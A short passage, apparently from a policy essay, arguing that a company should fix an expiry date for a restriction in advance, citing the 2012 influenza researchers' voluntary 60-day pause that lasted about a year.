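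The company should set an end date for the restriction in advance. In January 2012, during the dispute over the bird flu papers, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. If the restriction expired unless the company published new evidence, the people who wanted to extend it would have to justify doing so.
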